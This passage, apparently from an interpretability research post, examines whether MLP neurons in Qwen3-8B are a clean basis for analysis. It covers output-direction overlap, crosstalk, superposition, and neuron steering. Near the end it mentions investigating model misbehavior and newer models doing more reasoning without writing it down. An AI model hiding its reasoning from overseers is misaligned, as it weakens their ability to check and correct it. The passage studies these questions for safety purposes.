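At least one pair of output directions must have an overlap of 0.0128 or more in absolute value. If every overlap has exactly this magnitude, deleting a neuron that contributes a vector of length 1 changes the readout along its own output direction by 1 and the other 12,287 readouts by a combined 1.41 (root sum of squares).

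These overlaps are smaller than those in the Gemma dictionary, but many more neurons are active at once. If 2,500 neurons, about a fifth of the layer, contributed equally with random signs, typical crosstalk on one readout would be √2,500 × 0.0128, or 0.64, compared with 0.09 for 20 active dictionary entries. Real activations are less even, so a few strong neurons would stand out more than this estimate suggests.

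All 36 layers write to the same stream. Together they have 442,368 neurons, or 108 per dimension, which raises the minimum sum for an average neuron from 2 to 107. If output vectors in Qwen3-8B keep their meaning across layers, as Shone and Dunlap found in the models they studied, neurons in different layers must share the same limited set of directions.

The narrow stream also loses information, because one layer's neuron values can change in at least 8,192 independent ways without changing what the layer adds to the stream. A later layer therefore generally cannot recover which neurons were active, although sparse activity makes recovery easier, as it does for a dictionary.

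Clean neurons are therefore compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts this combination in well-trained transformers without spare capacity, because the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do and superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Linsefors also notes that one method of splitting up a model's parameters found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. On this view, neurons filter crosstalk when they read from the residual stream and create more when they write back to it.

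Overlap in the stream also complicates experiments that push single neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole activation vector, so these replies may reflect neighboring directions as much as the neuron's usual function.

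Neurons can still be useful without being fully separate. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### The difficulty of a complete account

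Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Readable neurons would supply the components, but their interactions would still need explaining. In the one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, millions of small connections were useful, even though the input and output tokens already had clear meanings.

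The update does not settle whether neurons are a cleaner basis, because Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the shift, such as the need to investigate misbehavior and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Understanding the neurons that were strongly active during a single incident may be enough to investigate it.
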